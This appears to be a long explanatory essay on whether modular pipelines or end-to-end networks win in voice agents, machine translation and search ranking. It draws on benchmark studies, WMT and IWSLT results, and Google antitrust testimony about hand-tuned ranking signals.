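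Mishearing accounted for much of the cascades' trouble. Cascades that transcribed names, dates and codes more accurately completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93 across the seven systems. When Bogavelli and colleagues gave the simulated callers French accents and added café noise, the cascades completed 19 percentage points fewer tasks on average, while the speech-to-speech models lost no more than five. But speech-to-speech models broke company policy more often, and their share of conversations with a violation was about 25 percentage points higher. That gap may be partly an artefact, since an agent that fails early has fewer chances to break a rule.

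Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, reached a different conclusion about noise. Commercial agents differ in their language models as well as their architecture, so Billa compared speech models with cascades built on the same language model. In most uses the speech models behaved like expensive cascades, and in heavy noise they did worse. Billa also found the literal transcript inside the speech models' intermediate layers, and showed that the models needed this text to produce their answers. Training had therefore produced something close to a cascade's text interface, even though nobody had designed one into the models. The conflict with *EVA-Bench* is probably due to differences in the recognisers and speech models compared, and neither result shows that one architecture always performs better in noise.

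Tool use is the strongest argument for keeping the cascade. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 completed 85% of a set of customer-service tasks in text, while voice agents completed 31 to 51% with clean audio and 26 to 38% with noise and varied accents. A cascade lets a company use the stronger text model, although that model will still act on any transcription errors. The advantage can also be small. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), putting a recogniser in front of Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live improved its tool use by only 0.9 points over giving it the audio directly.

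Text between the stages also lets engineers log what the agent received, correct a product name or block a reply before the synthesiser speaks it. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) uses the partial transcript to guess which tool the user's request will need, and starts it while the user is still talking. GPT-Live passes tool calls to a separate text model, so the product isn't a single model either.

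Gradium, a voice-technology vendor, says cascades are still the dominant design in production in 2026, mainly because tool use is reliable in text. It adds that language models improve faster than speech models, so companies want to be able to swap them. A vendor's account of its own market is weak evidence, but Baldwin and Clark made the same argument about swapping parts of computers.

The second view fits these assistants better than the first. Companies have huge amounts of text to train language models and plenty of transcribed speech to train recognisers, but far fewer recordings of whole calls in which an agent took the right actions. A cascade can learn from each of the large collections separately, though the errors on spoken amounts show the harm this separation can do. If calls handled by speech-to-speech agents supply the missing recordings, the case for the cascade will depend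 increasingly on control.

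## Translation: did ready-made training pairs decide how fast the pipeline went?

Parliaments, international bodies and companies have published the same documents in several languages for decades, so researchers could collect hundreds of millions of words of translated text without paying for translations. Recordings paired with translations are much rarer. Roughly speaking, text translation went end to end early and speech translation late, as we would expect if the supply of training pairs determined when pipelines disappeared. But translation also had low stakes, shared tests and a few large providers, any of which might explain why it changed quickly.

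### How the phrase-based pipeline worked

Before switching to neural networks, most large translation services used phrase-based statistical systems. Engineers built these from sentences paired with their translations. Nobody had marked which words corresponded, so a program had to work that out first, a step called word alignment.

Suppose the collection has only two pairs, *vino tinto* / *red wine* and *vino blanco* / *white wine*. The program starts by treating every word pairing within a sentence pair as equally likely. *Wine* appears with *vino* in both pairs, so it gets half of the pairings for *vino*, while *red* and *white* get a quarter each. The program uses these shares to recalculate the pairings, which raises the share for *wine* to 60%. After more rounds it approaches 100%, which leaves *red* for *tinto* and *white* for *blanco*.

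The program then collects every short run of words that lines up with a run in the other language. It stores these pairs in a phrase table, with a count of how often each translation occurred. If *vino tinto* appears 100 times and lines up with *red wine* in 90 of them, that entry gets a score of 0.9. A reordering model scores how far the translation departs from the original word order. A language model, trained only on text in the target language, scores how natural the result sounds.

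To translate a sentence, the system tries many ways of cutting it into phrases, translating them and arranging the results. It keeps the candidate with the highest weighted sum of log scores:

score = λ₁ log(phrase score) + λ₂ log(reordering score) + λ₃ log(language model score)

Here are two candidates for the same Spanish sentence, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.8 and logarithms to base 10.

| Candidate | Phrase score | Reordering score | Language model score | Weighted total |
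|---|---|---|---|---|
| He drank red wine | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.001 | −2.95 |
| He drank wine red | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.00001 | −4.32 |

The second candidate keeps the Spanish order and does better on the first two scores, but it loses because English speakers hardly ever write "wine red".

A program sets the weights by trying different values on a small set of sentences and keeping those that give the best final translations. This is joint training on a tiny scale, because only a dozen or so weights are fitted to the final output. The millions of entries in the phrase table and the language model come from separate counts.

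The system's main weakness was reordering words over long distances. German often puts a verb at the end of a clause, many words away from its subject, and a system that handles a few words at a time has little basis for moving the verb that far.

### The network that replaced it

The neural design that replaced this pipeline has two halves, trained as one network. An encoder turns each word of the original into a vector that also reflects the words around it. A decoder then produces the translation one piece at a time, based on the original and the translation so far. Early versions compressed the whole sentence into a single vector and did badly on long sentences. Attention, which speech researchers later adopted, largely fixed this by recalculating how much weight to give each original word for each piece of the translation.

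Training adjusts the whole network to predict each next word of a human translation. The system has no phrase table, reordering model or separate language model.

The attention weights look like a readable word alignment, but Koehn and Knowles (2017) warn in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* that the two can differ dramatically. When the network generates a verb, for instance, it may also attend to the verb's subject, so an engineer who reads the weights as an alignment could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

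### From research to Google in two years

In 2014 Sutskever, Vinyals and Le at Google reported that a group of five such networks scored 34.8 BLEU when translating news from English to French, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

The field could check such claims every year at WMT, first a workshop and now a conference on machine translation, where teams translate the same new texts and human judges compare the results. In 2015 a neural system from Montreal was among the top-ranked entries for English to German. A year later, the University of Edinburgh entered neural systems in eight translation directions, and seven of them were best or joint best among systems restricted to the official training data.

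Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues examined the reasons in *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (2016). One neural and three phrase-based systems had translated English TED talks into German, and professional translators corrected the output. A program then sorted the corrected errors into wrong word forms, wrong words and wrong word order. The neural output needed 26% less correction than the best phrase-based output. It had 19% fewer word-form errors and 17% fewer wrong words, but half as many word-order errors and 70% fewer misplaced verbs. The biggest gain was therefore in word order, where the old pipeline worked with too little of the sentence. According to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), an extended study confirmed the findings for English to French, though the neural system made more errors on proper nouns.

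For *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017), a different team marked errors by hand in English news translated into Croatian, a language with many word endings. The neural system made 54% fewer errors than the plain phrase-based one.

When Google launched its neural translation system in September 2016, Le and Schuster announced that it cut translation errors by 55 to 85% on several major language pairs. The figure was based on bilingual raters, who scored translations of sentences from Wikipedia and news sites from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). For English to Spanish, the older phrase-based system averaged 4.89, the neural system 5.43 and human translators 5.50, so the neural system closed about 88% of the gap between the old system and the humans. For Chinese to English, the scores were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64, and it closed about 60% of the gap.

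So the percentages measure a gap in average ratings, not the number of mistakes. The raters also saw isolated and fairly simple sentences, which hides errors such as translating a name differently from one paragraph to the next. Even so, the improvement was large. In speech recognition, by comparison, moving from a hybrid system to joint training cut errors by at most 16% in the comparisons at Google and Microsoft.

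Smaller organisations switched to neural translation at the same time. Koehn and Knowles list the translation company Systran and WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, among those that had adopted it by 2016.

### How much text the network needed

Koehn and Knowles ran almost exactly the test needed to check the first view. They trained both designs on English-Spanish collections ranging from 0.4 million to 385.7 million English words and tested them on news.

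| English words in training pairs | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural network overtook the phrase-based system at about 15 million words of training text. Below a few million, the network was useless. With the smallest collection, it turned "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body. The phrase-based system's translations were also poor, but they were related to the original.

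Koehn and Knowles also tested the value of the separate language model by giving the phrase-based system 2 billion words of extra Spanish text with no English counterpart. With all the training pairs, the extra text raised the system's score from 28.4 to 30.4 and cut the network's lead from 2.7 points to 0.7. A standard network of the time learned only from pairs, so it could not use that text directly. On the second view, modules have this advantage because each can learn from whatever data exists for its own step.

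Engineers soon found a way to train the network on the same text. In back-translation, a system translates Spanish sentences into English, and the team adds the resulting pairs to the training data. The English may be clumsy, but the network learns to write the Spanish, which is genuine. Teams still use such methods a decade later.

The amount of training text that networks needed to overtake phrase-based systems also fell. Sennrich and Zhang replied in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019) that networks had failed on small collections largely because researchers used settings designed for big ones. They used a smaller vocabulary of word pieces, smaller training batches and heavier dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to keep it from simply memorising examples. With about 100,000 words of training text, their German-English network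 slightly outperformed a phrase-based system. The languages and test texts differ from those of Koehn and Knowles, so the two thresholds aren't strictly comparable, but the later one is more than a hundred times lower.

This weakens any claim that text translation switched because it had passed some fixed amount of data. The large collections let engineers succeed with crude early methods, but better methods would have needed much less data.

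Koehn and Knowles's own results also show that a word count is a poor measure of whether there is enough data. They trained separate German-English systems on law, medicine, computing, the Koran and film subtitles. When systems were tested on the subject they were trained on, the neural one won for subtitles, which had 114 million words, and for computing, which had only 3 million, but lost for law, which had 18 million. Manuals and menus for software may be repetitive enough that 3 million words cover most of what the network has to learn.

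The larger problem was translating subjects a system hadn't trained on. The neural system did worse than the phrase-based one in 17 of the 20 combinations of training and test subjects. When the systems trained on medical text translated law, for example, the neural one scored 3.9 and the phrase-based one 10.2. Both translations were too poor to use, but the systems failed in different ways, which matters to anyone who relies on the output.

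### What customers lost

The neural system trained on the Koran translated *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you") as "Take heed of your own souls." The phrase-based system trained on medical text translated it as "Schaue by dich around." A reader who knows no German can see that the second translation is wrong but has no reason to suspect the first.

The same thing happened with rare words inside a familiar subject. The German verb *einkesselte*, which means "closed in on", appeared in neither system's training data. The phrase-based system left it in German, while the network produced a sentence in which the police had "stabbed" the man. Overall, the network translated more unseen words correctly, 60.1% against 53.2%, but its errors were harder to notice.

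Networks also left out words. Koehn and Knowles estimate that their network dropped 5.9% of the original words, compared with 3.5% for the phrase-based system, although the two had the same overall score. Missing words were the most noticeable fault in Systran's new product, according to *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016), though its reviewers considered half of the omissions acceptable.

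With neural systems, business customers lost control over terminology. A toolmaker may need the Spanish word *llave* translated as "wrench" rather than "key" every time. In a phrase-based system, an engineer could attach the required translation to the word, and the system would use it. Engineers could also trace a bad translation to an entry in the phrase table, find the sentence pairs behind it and delete them. A neural network has no such entry, and Koehn and Knowles write that the reason for its choice of words is "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values". Systran had built special handling for names into its neural system but hadn't connected it in time for the release.

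Engineers later restored much of this control in other ways. One method restricts the search to translations that contain the required term. This guarantees that the term appears, but sometimes in the wrong place or with the wrong ending. Another method puts the required translation next to the original word in the input during training, so the network learns to copy it and fit it into the sentence. These translations read better, but the network can leave the term out. WMT still runs shared tasks on terminology, and *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes an entry in the latest one.

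With a general-purpose language model, the customer can put the glossary in the instructions. WMT (2026) listed glossaries, formality and file formats such as HTML among the features it was considering for its main 2026 task. Entrants received instructions with each text, and WMT warned that failing to follow them would count as an error. Engineers could once enforce terminology through a setting, but it is now an instruction that the model usually follows.

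Systran, which sells to businesses, and WIPO, which translates patents, both adopted neural translation in the same year as Google. A wrong technical term in a patent can change what an inventor owns. If repair and accountability keep pipelines in use, customers who need control should keep them longest. Some of Systran's and WIPO's customers may have objected to the change, and a company can run both systems for a while. Still, better translations seem to have mattered more than control, even to organisations with good reasons to want both.

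### General-purpose language models

Within a decade, companies' general-purpose language models had in turn replaced the encoder-decoder network. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in nine language pairs that year.

By 2025 nearly every entrant used a language model. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems, including 20 language models that the organisers ran themselves with a simple instruction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the organisers hadn't adapted to translation, came top in 14 language pairs. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. The organisers deliberately chose difficult texts, and the best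 systems still had trouble with specialised terms and unusual language.

The contest also showed the danger of relying on automatic scores. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower. Some teams had used the same kind of scoring program to train their systems or select their output, which made a high score a less reliable sign of a good translation.

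Many of these entries were a new kind of pipeline. Sixteen teams had a language model correct a first translation or reason about it. Eleven produced many candidates and chose the one most similar on average to the rest, and nine used a separate model that estimates quality without seeing a human translation. In the University of Amsterdam's 2026 entry, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models write a series of revised candidates, then compare them two at a time and vote for a winner. On the 2025 texts, this method clearly beat scoring each candidate separately.

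As in speech recognition, engineers had added modules back for accuracy, which counts against the first view. But they no longer divided translation into phrases, word order and fluency, as the old pipelines had. Each new stage handles a complete translation and passes all its information to the next as ordinary text. The boundaries follow the order of work (write, check, revise) rather than a theory of language, so Sutton's argument hardly applies to them.

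Even strong translation systems still make many serious mistakes. *In the Blind* (2026) analyses WMT's 2026 human evaluation, in which annotators marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and graded 49% of the errors as major. That total includes both weak and strong systems, so it doesn't show the best models' error rate.

### Speech translation, where pairs were scarce

Translating speech into text in another language allows a comparison within the same field, because it involves the same languages, many of the same research groups and some of the same companies, but has far fewer complete training examples.

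People speak about 9,000 words an hour, so matching the 385.7 million words in Koehn and Knowles's largest collection would take about 43,000 hours of translated recordings. MuST-C, a collection of TED talks widely used around 2020, has roughly 400 hours for each language pair, or between 3 and 4 million words. With that much text, Koehn and Knowles's network was still far behind the phrase-based system.

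A direct model, which goes from audio to translated text in one network, needs examples that contain both the audio and the translation, and these are scarce. A cascade avoids the shortage because its recogniser can learn from transcribed speech and its translator from text.

By 2021 the direct models had nevertheless caught up on at least one test. *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2021) compared strong systems of both kinds on TED talks translated from English into German, Italian and Spanish. Professional translators corrected the output, as in the 2016 study. The two designs needed about the same amount of correction, and people could neither tell their translations apart nor consistently prefer one. But the team built the direct systems with help from the parts of a pipeline, first training their audio networks on speech recognition and using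 a text translation model to create extra training examples.

Cascades then regained the lead over direct models, beating them in the 2024 and 2025 evaluations of IWSLT, the yearly conference on spoken language translation, according to *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025). The best cascades joined a strong speech recogniser to a large language model. Text translation had improved greatly, and a cascade could use the improvement at once by replacing its second module.

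Papi and colleagues tested 22 systems on 16 collections of speech, covering 13 language pairs and conditions such as noise, accents and hesitation. Four were direct models and 12 were cascades. The other six were speech language models, which attach an audio network to a language model already trained on text. Most scores came from xCOMET, an automatic measure with a maximum of 100. A 2-point gap means human judges would agree on the better system about 90% of the time.

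The direct models did worst. One of them, Seamless, can also transcribe. The score was 77.1 when Seamless translated English speeches from the European Parliament directly, and 91.0 when it only transcribed them and a language model called Aya translated the transcripts. Aya has learned from far more text than Seamless, so the difference reflects that extra text more than the benefit of splitting the task into modules.

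Cascades were the most reliable overall, but two of the speech language models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat them on many tests. Human judges scored a small sample of 60 items for each of eight language pairs. On average they gave a cascade 81.7 out of 100, Voxtral 80.4 and Seamless 78.3. The order varied a lot between language pairs, and the direct model came first by more than five points for English to Spanish. Voxtral left something out ten times and the cascade did so six times.

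A fairer comparison keeps the language model fixed. Papi and colleagues paired Qwen3, the language model inside Qwen3-Omni, with each of four speech recognisers. Qwen3-Omni beat the best of these cascades in five of seven tests and narrowly lost the other two.

| Test | Qwen3-Omni | Best cascade with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Read sentences, from English | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| Read sentences, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 |
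| Crowd-recorded sentences, from English | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| Crowd-recorded sentences, into English | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Parliamentary speeches, from English | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Parliamentary speeches, into English | 87.4 | 87.9 |
| Online videos, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 |

No gap in the table reaches 2 points. The best cascade also changes from row to row, so a company using only one recogniser would do somewhat worse than the last column. The cascade with Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, trailed in all seven tests, by 1 to 3.6 points. So merging the parts probably helps a little when the language model is the same. Billa's study of voice assistants found no such advantage in most uses, and merged systems did worse in heavy noise. Papi and colleagues, however, list noise among the conditions where speech language models can do better than cascades.

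A cascade may lose the most accuracy on names. Qwen3-Omni got 74.5% of the names in parliamentary speeches exactly right, against 65.1% for a cascade of Whisper and Aya. Once a recogniser has misspelt a name, a translation model that receives only the transcript can rarely correct it. Kocmi and colleagues found that speech was the hardest kind of material to translate at WMT in 2025, and they suspect that errors in the automatic transcripts were the cause.

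People who build these systems have not settled on one approach. A Valencian group chose a cascade for the 2026 IWSLT task on simultaneous translation, which requires translating while the speaker is still talking. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) attributes the choice to the previous year's results, the findings of Papi and colleagues, and the freedom to choose components. The group also hopes to learn from the cascade which audio and text components to combine later in a speech language model.

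When the translation must also be spoken, the best system depends on the measure. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) compared two cascades with two end-to-end models, Seamless and Qwen3-Omni. Qwen3-Omni scored highest when a program graded the written translations, but a two-stage cascade scored highest when the program graded transcripts of the spoken output. The end-to-end models sounded much more natural than the cascades in languages other than English.

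### Was it the data?

Low stakes may have been necessary for text translation's fast switch to end-to-end networks, but they can't explain why speech translation kept its pipeline longer, because a wrong translation does about the same harm whether the original was spoken or written. Because most users only wanted the gist of a web page, Google could release a network that sometimes dropped words or invented sentences. A maker of medical devices could not have used such a network to translate its safety warnings.

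Shared benchmarks don't explain the difference either, because both kinds of translation had a yearly public contest well before neural networks arrived. The contests probably sped up both changes by showing quickly and publicly which design was better, but in the speech translation contests, cascades stayed competitive or ahead.

A few dominant providers made the switch look sudden. Google could move every user of a language pair to a new system without asking a supplier or regulator. But Systran and WIPO, which lacked Google's reach, switched in the same year, and large companies had less reason to replace their speech translation cascades, though they could have done so just as easily.

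The availability of training data fits the comparison best. It also explains why direct speech translation models caught up with cascades when researchers created extra training examples, fell behind when cascades gained language models trained on vast amounts of text, and became competitive again once engineers put such a language model inside the direct network. But speech is also a harder input than text, with longer sequences, noise and no gaps between words, so direct models might have lagged somewhat even with equal data.

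The first and second views both predict this pattern, so it doesn't favor either, but the second better explains how the gap closed. The successful single models got most of their training from text and recordings collected for other tasks, as the modules of a cascade do, before their parts were joined. They therefore didn't need 43,000 hours of translated speech.

Plentiful training pairs made the switch to end-to-end translation possible, but its speed probably depended at least as much on the weakness of the pipeline it replaced. Speech recognition and translation both had notable end-to-end results in 2014, but Google launched neural translation in 2016 and an end-to-end recogniser only in 2019. A shortage of data can't explain the whole delay, since by 2017 Google had enough transcribed speech for an end-to-end recogniser to beat its production system. A recogniser also had to show words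 as the user spoke and fit on a phone, while a translation service could wait for the whole sentence and run in a data centre. The gain was also much greater in translation, where the old pipeline handled word order badly and one network halved those errors.

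## Search ranking: is being able to find faults worth some accuracy?

Companies that adopted neural translation got better translations but could no longer trace a bad one to an entry in a phrase table. Google's search engineers say they made the opposite choice, tuning most of the ranking formula by hand so that they could find and fix its faults. They kept it that way after a learned formula had matched it in the company's own tests.

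### From billions of pages to ten links

A search engine can't examine every page on the web for each query, so it narrows down the pages in stages. Pandu Nayak, who has led Google's work on ranking, described the company's stages at its US antitrust trial in 2023. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak* summarises his testimony.

1. **Retrieve.** For every word, the index lists the pages that contain it. For the query *lemon tree pruning*, the program goes down three lists and keeps the pages that appear on all of them. Pages that are likely to be good come early in each list, so the program can stop once it has tens of thousands.
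2. **Score.** Formulas based on perhaps a hundred signals, such as how well the page's words match the query, cut these to a few hundred.
3. **Re-rank.** Slower neural networks adjust the scores of the best pages. One of them, RankBrain, looks at only the top 20 or 30.

Nayak put the size of the index in 2020 at "maybe" 400 billion pages.

Search engines order the stages this way to save computation. If a network needs a thousandth of a second per page, it can check 30 pages in 0.03 seconds, but 20,000 pages would take 20 seconds. More computers would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation. Any search engine with a slow model therefore has a reason to run a faster filter first, even if nobody needs to trace its faults. Saving computation doesn't explain the hand-tuned signals in the scoring stage.

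### A formula that engineers can read

The Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025, exhibit PXR0356) and *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025, exhibit PXR0357) describe those signals. Both exhibits date from when the court was considering remedies.

Hyung-Jin Kim said that Google's engineers hand-craft almost every signal except RankBrain and a later network, DeepRank. They look at the data, choose a curve (often a sigmoid, a stretched S shape) and work out where its threshold should be. In the extreme case they pick the midpoint by eye, but for most signals they fit the curve statistically to page content, users' clicks and labels from human raters. Even when data helps set the numbers, an engineer has chosen the curve's shape and can read and change it.

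Google combines three basic signals into a score for topicality, or how relevant a page is to the query. These signals measure the links that point to the page, the words on it, and how long users stay after clicking. A separate quality score reflects how trustworthy the page is. Another signal, Navboost, counts which results users clicked for each query over the past 13 months. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that Navboost is "just a big table", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025).

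Nayak explained that each top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals. Logarithms keep one very large value from dominating the sum, because going from 5 to 10 adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Engineers also make each signal monotonic, so raising it always moves a page's rank in the same direction.

During the call, he searched for "james allan umass" and opened an internal debugging window. It showed how Google had expanded the query, for instance from "umass" to "University of Massachusetts". A table listed each of the ten results with its score for every top-level signal and its total score. Another view compared any two results signal by signal.

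Suppose a gardener complains that a low-quality site outranks a university's guide for *lemon tree pruning*. With invented numbers, and a total that simply adds the signals, the comparison might look like this:

| Signal | University guide | Low-quality site | Site's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topicality | 2.1 | 3.0 | +0.9 |
| Navboost | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Quality | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Total | 4.4 | 4.7 | +0.3 |

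Topicality is what puts the site ahead, so the engineer looks at the raw signals behind it. With weights of 1 and logarithms to base 10, they are:

- Links: 10 for both pages, which adds 1.0 to each.
- Words: 5 for the guide and 40 for the site, which adds 0.7 and 1.6.
- Clicks: 2.5 for both, which adds 0.4 to each.

The whole difference comes from the words, because the site repeats "lemon tree" in every sentence. The engineer could flatten the curve above 10, so that further repetition adds nothing to the score. The site's total would then fall to 4.1, and the guide would move ahead with its unchanged 4.4.

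The readable formula makes the fault easy to find, but engineers can't tell from it whether the repair will harm other results. The new curve applies to every query, and a parts catalogue may have good reason to repeat a word. Google therefore tests such changes on samples of queries (Nayak's example was 15,000) whose results human raters have already scored.

A learned ranker could take the same inputs and let each one's effect depend on the others. For example, repetition might help sites with few links and hurt the rest. An engineer could still change the word signal, rerun the ranker and see that repetition affected this result. But the ranker would have no single curve to flatten, and retraining it on new examples could reorder results for unrelated queries.

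### Kim's reason and its setting

Kim said most of Google's signals are hand-crafted because "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". He said Microsoft builds very complex systems with machine learning, so its engineers struggle to find and fix faults, and that deep learning had made this worse. He called the difference a big advantage for Google over Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

He was speaking about a rival, and his account helped Google's position in the case. Both exhibits record calls with James Allan, a professor serving as an expert in the case, and Google's lawyers took part. Google was resisting remedies that would make it share data with competitors. Kim argued repeatedly that such data would let competitors copy years of work on curves and thresholds, and that argument is stronger if people did most of that work.

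Still, Google's staff had given the same reason long before the remedies hearing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Machine Learning Won't Take Over The Google Algorithm* (2017) reports that Gary Illyes, who speaks for the company to website owners, said in 2016 and again in 2017 that machine learning wouldn't take over ranking because it is too hard to debug. Kim's explanation was therefore probably sincere, but he could still be wrong about Microsoft.

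### What Microsoft gained by learning the formula

In 2004, Microsoft decided to use machine learning to improve its ranking formula. Its existing system, the Flying Dutchman, needed several days and a cluster of computers to produce a new ranking model, and could only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) introduced a neural network called RankNet as an alternative. In Microsoft's retrospective *RankNet*, Chris Burges recalls that the network gave significantly more relevant results and trained in a couple of hours on one machine.

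RankNet learned from pairs of pages that people had rated for the same query. If it scored the worse page higher, training pushed the two scores towards the right order. But training gave as much weight to a pair near the bottom of the list as to one at the top, where users look.

Microsoft measured quality with NDCG, which gives the top results much more weight. Under the usual version, swapping the first and second results matters about 30 times as much as swapping the ninth and tenth, if the pages differ equally in relevance. NDCG changes only when two pages trade places, so it blocks the error signal, as a recogniser's firm choice of a word does. LambdaRank, the next version, solved this by multiplying RankNet's push on each pair by the amount that swapping the pair would change NDCG.

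LambdaMART then applied the same idea to boosted decision trees, which are long series of small trees of yes-or-no questions, each correcting the ones before. A combination of these models won Yahoo's 2010 ranking contest, which had 1,055 registered teams. Burges writes in *Machine Learning for Industry* that the results were close and that the top five systems all used boosted trees in some form. By then, training had become roughly a hundred times faster than with the neural network.

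Burges doesn't say how much any version improved Bing's results. He considers fast training more important than the choice of algorithm, because it lets engineers try more ideas on more data. This partly answers Kim, although Burges wasn't replying to him. If a team can retrain and test the whole ranker in hours, it can try several repairs in a day without finding the exact cause of the fault.

Nikhil Dandekar, who worked on Bing's search from 2007 to 2013, says in *Do Search Engine Algorithms Get More Complicated Over Time?* that ranking systems grow steadily more complicated as engineers add small improvements, and become simpler when machine learning replaces complex hand-written rules. Curves that are easy to read when there are ten of them may not be when there are a hundred and different teams have adjusted them for 20 years.

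Bing also used a modular pipeline. It first filtered out most pages, then computed several thousand values for each remaining page, such as whether the title contained a word from the query. People designed those inputs, and only the step that combined them into one score was learned. The two companies therefore disagreed about a single module in otherwise similar pipelines. Google's larger market share doesn't show that its approach was better, since Google also had more data, more money and the default position on many devices.

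### Catastrophic errors and the search chief's doubts

Google had considered the same step. glinden's *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) quotes the computer scientist Anand Rajaraman's May 2008 account of a conversation with Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. Norvig said that Google's best learned model was as good as the hand-tuned formula on the company's own measures, and sometimes better, but that Google still used the formula.

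He suggested two reasons. One was hubris, in that the experts who had built the formula believed they could beat a machine. The other was a worry that a learned model might make catastrophic errors on searches unlike any in its training data. The second reason concerns how often the system fails badly, whereas Kim's argument concerns how easily people can repair it.

The worry is reasonable. If no page in the training data repeats a word more than 50 times, a flexible model can give almost any score to a page that repeats one 5,000 times, because nothing in training limited its score for such pages. A curve that rises and then levels off can't exceed its maximum. But Norvig reported a belief, not a test result, and engineers can also fail to foresee problems. Nayak recalled reports that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust occur" was a Holocaust denial page. The mostly hand-tuned system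 hadn't prevented this, although engineers later changed it so that reliable sources came first.

Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search until 2016, approved the first use of RankBrain but hesitated to use machine learning more widely, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?*. He was concerned that its behaviour was unpredictable and opaque. Fortune (2016) reported that his successor was John Giannandrea, Google's head of machine learning. Kim was still describing hand-crafted signals nine years later, which suggests that Singhal's caution was not the main obstacle to replacing the formula.

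### Learned signals enter as modules

Google launched RankBrain in 2015 as one of hundreds of ranking signals. Wei (2015) quotes a press report that it had become the third most important within months. The report also described a test in which search engineers and RankBrain guessed which of several pages Google would rank first. The engineers were right 70% of the time and RankBrain 80%. The test measured how well each could predict Google's existing ranking, but some accounts took the result to mean that RankBrain ranked pages better than people did.

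DeepRank came later and used BERT, Google's language model. RankEmbed also works at the retrieval stage. One network turns the query into a vector, and another does the same for each page. To score a page, RankEmbed multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. For a query at (0.9, 0.1), a page at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and one at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. Google can compute the page vectors in advance, which makes RankEmbed very fast, and it can find relevant pages that the word lists miss.

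Nayak says RankEmbed does well on common queries but can do badly on rare ones. According to court papers quoted by Hobo Web, the BERT version particularly helped with rare queries. Both could be true if the BERT version handled rare queries better than the earlier version but still worse than Google's full system.

Nayak said engineers then found they could decompose DeepRank's output into signals resembling traditional ones, and that combining these with the traditional signals produced better results. Kim described a related system, eDeepRank, as an attempt to break language-model signals into components to make them more transparent, though he knew little about its details. Google seems to have gained both accuracy and readability here, but it is uncertain how readable the components are, because Glasmachers' warning about module labels applies to them too.

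Google often introduced learned models where it could isolate them. Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares Insight On Black Box AI Models In Search* reports an example from Nikola Todorovic, an engineering director at Google Search. SafeSearch, which filters explicit results, used an image classifier that produced a single signal for how explicit a picture was, and the team could retrain it without disturbing the main ranking. When Nayak was asked at the trial, in effect, whether such systems might take over completely, he said it would be risky to use them "as an end-to-end top-level function" because that would make search very hard to control.

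### Language models around the old ranking

By January 2025 Nayak was saying that Google was rethinking search "from the ground-up", with a larger role for language models, though he mentioned their computing time as one constraint. What users see has since changed a great deal. AI Overviews puts a written summary above the links, and AI Mode answers in a conversation. McGill University's *Experts: Google search to prioritize AI* (2026) described a May 2026 overhaul as making search "entirely powered" by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash model. *Google Search gets major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that AI Mode received a newer model in November 2026.

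The ranking underneath has changed less. According to Google's guide for website owners, a language model first generates several related queries. For a question about a weedy lawn, these might include "best herbicides for lawns". The core ranking systems then find pages, and a model uses them to write an answer with links. Todorovic said in 2026 that retrieval and ranking under AI Overviews were still "the old school". AI Mode has a larger platform of its own but also runs on Search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* (2026).

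Google also continues to update the ranking separately. On 24 November 2026 it announced a December update aimed partly at longer and more complex queries (Schwartz, 2026, *Google preannounces December 2026 core update*).

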